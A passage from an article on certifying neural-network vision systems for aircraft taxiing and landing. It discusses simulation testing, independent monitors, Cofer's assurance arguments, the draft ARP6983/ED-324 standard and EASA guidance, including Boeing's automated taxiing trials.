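An error table would cover the intersection only if the test images did. Even if 1% of the images showed the intersection, the model would spread those errors over the whole taxiway. The real aircraft would encounter these errors one after another at the intersection, which is much more likely to take it off the line. The generator couldn't produce an image of an intersection unless it had learned from images of one.

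A backup like the one Collins built could stop the aircraft before it left the runway, but the network's estimate would still be wrong, and the aircraft might stop at the same intersection every time. Simulation therefore gives the best evidence about the network's weaknesses, and an independent monitor is the best protection against those nobody has found.

### What aviation guidance requires

Aviation has good reason to keep working on the problem. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility among the tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve.

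In 2023, Cofer wrote that the strictest level of assurance would require developers to use formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing to show that training had introduced no unintended behaviour. For a network with three numerical inputs, they could test 1,000 values of each, or a billion combinations. Testing images this densely is impossible. Cofer concluded that complex networks "will not yet be able to satisfy these objectives". The 2026 braking result weakens Cofer's argument about the size of vision networks, at least for small images, but not the argument that they lack requirements.

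Cofer also asked whether engineers could measure the completeness of training data in terms of scenarios instead of pixels. Berkeley's description of a runway scene had only six parameters, so engineers can check how well a set of images covers them. But the check covers only the chosen parameters, so if they left out snow, a set of images could look complete without showing any.

The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983 / ED-324, takes a similar approach. In Cofer's outline, developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may be used, such as dry runways in daylight. They then must show that their data are complete and representative for that domain. After training, they check how the network handles small disturbances, inputs near the edge of the domain, and new inputs that fall between the training examples.

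This gives developers a process to follow without having to define every runway image. But someone still has to judge whether 10,000 pictures represent "dry runways in daylight". EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on the draft that August. The draft covers only level C and below, so publishing it wouldn't settle how to approve a vision network at the two strictest levels.

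The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules in parallel. Ryan reports that its first proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, and that public comments closed in March 2026. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the person in charge may be somewhere else or not involved.

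The worked examples in EASA's guidance include a visual landing system from Daedalean and a camera-based automatic taxiing system from Boeing. Boeing (2025) describes trials at a NASA facility in California in which a Cessna Caravan taxied up and down a runway. The pilots hardly touched the controls while engineers sent digital commands from a nearby trailer. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing's demonstrations were part of a project with EASA to establish what regulators should require of safety-related AI.
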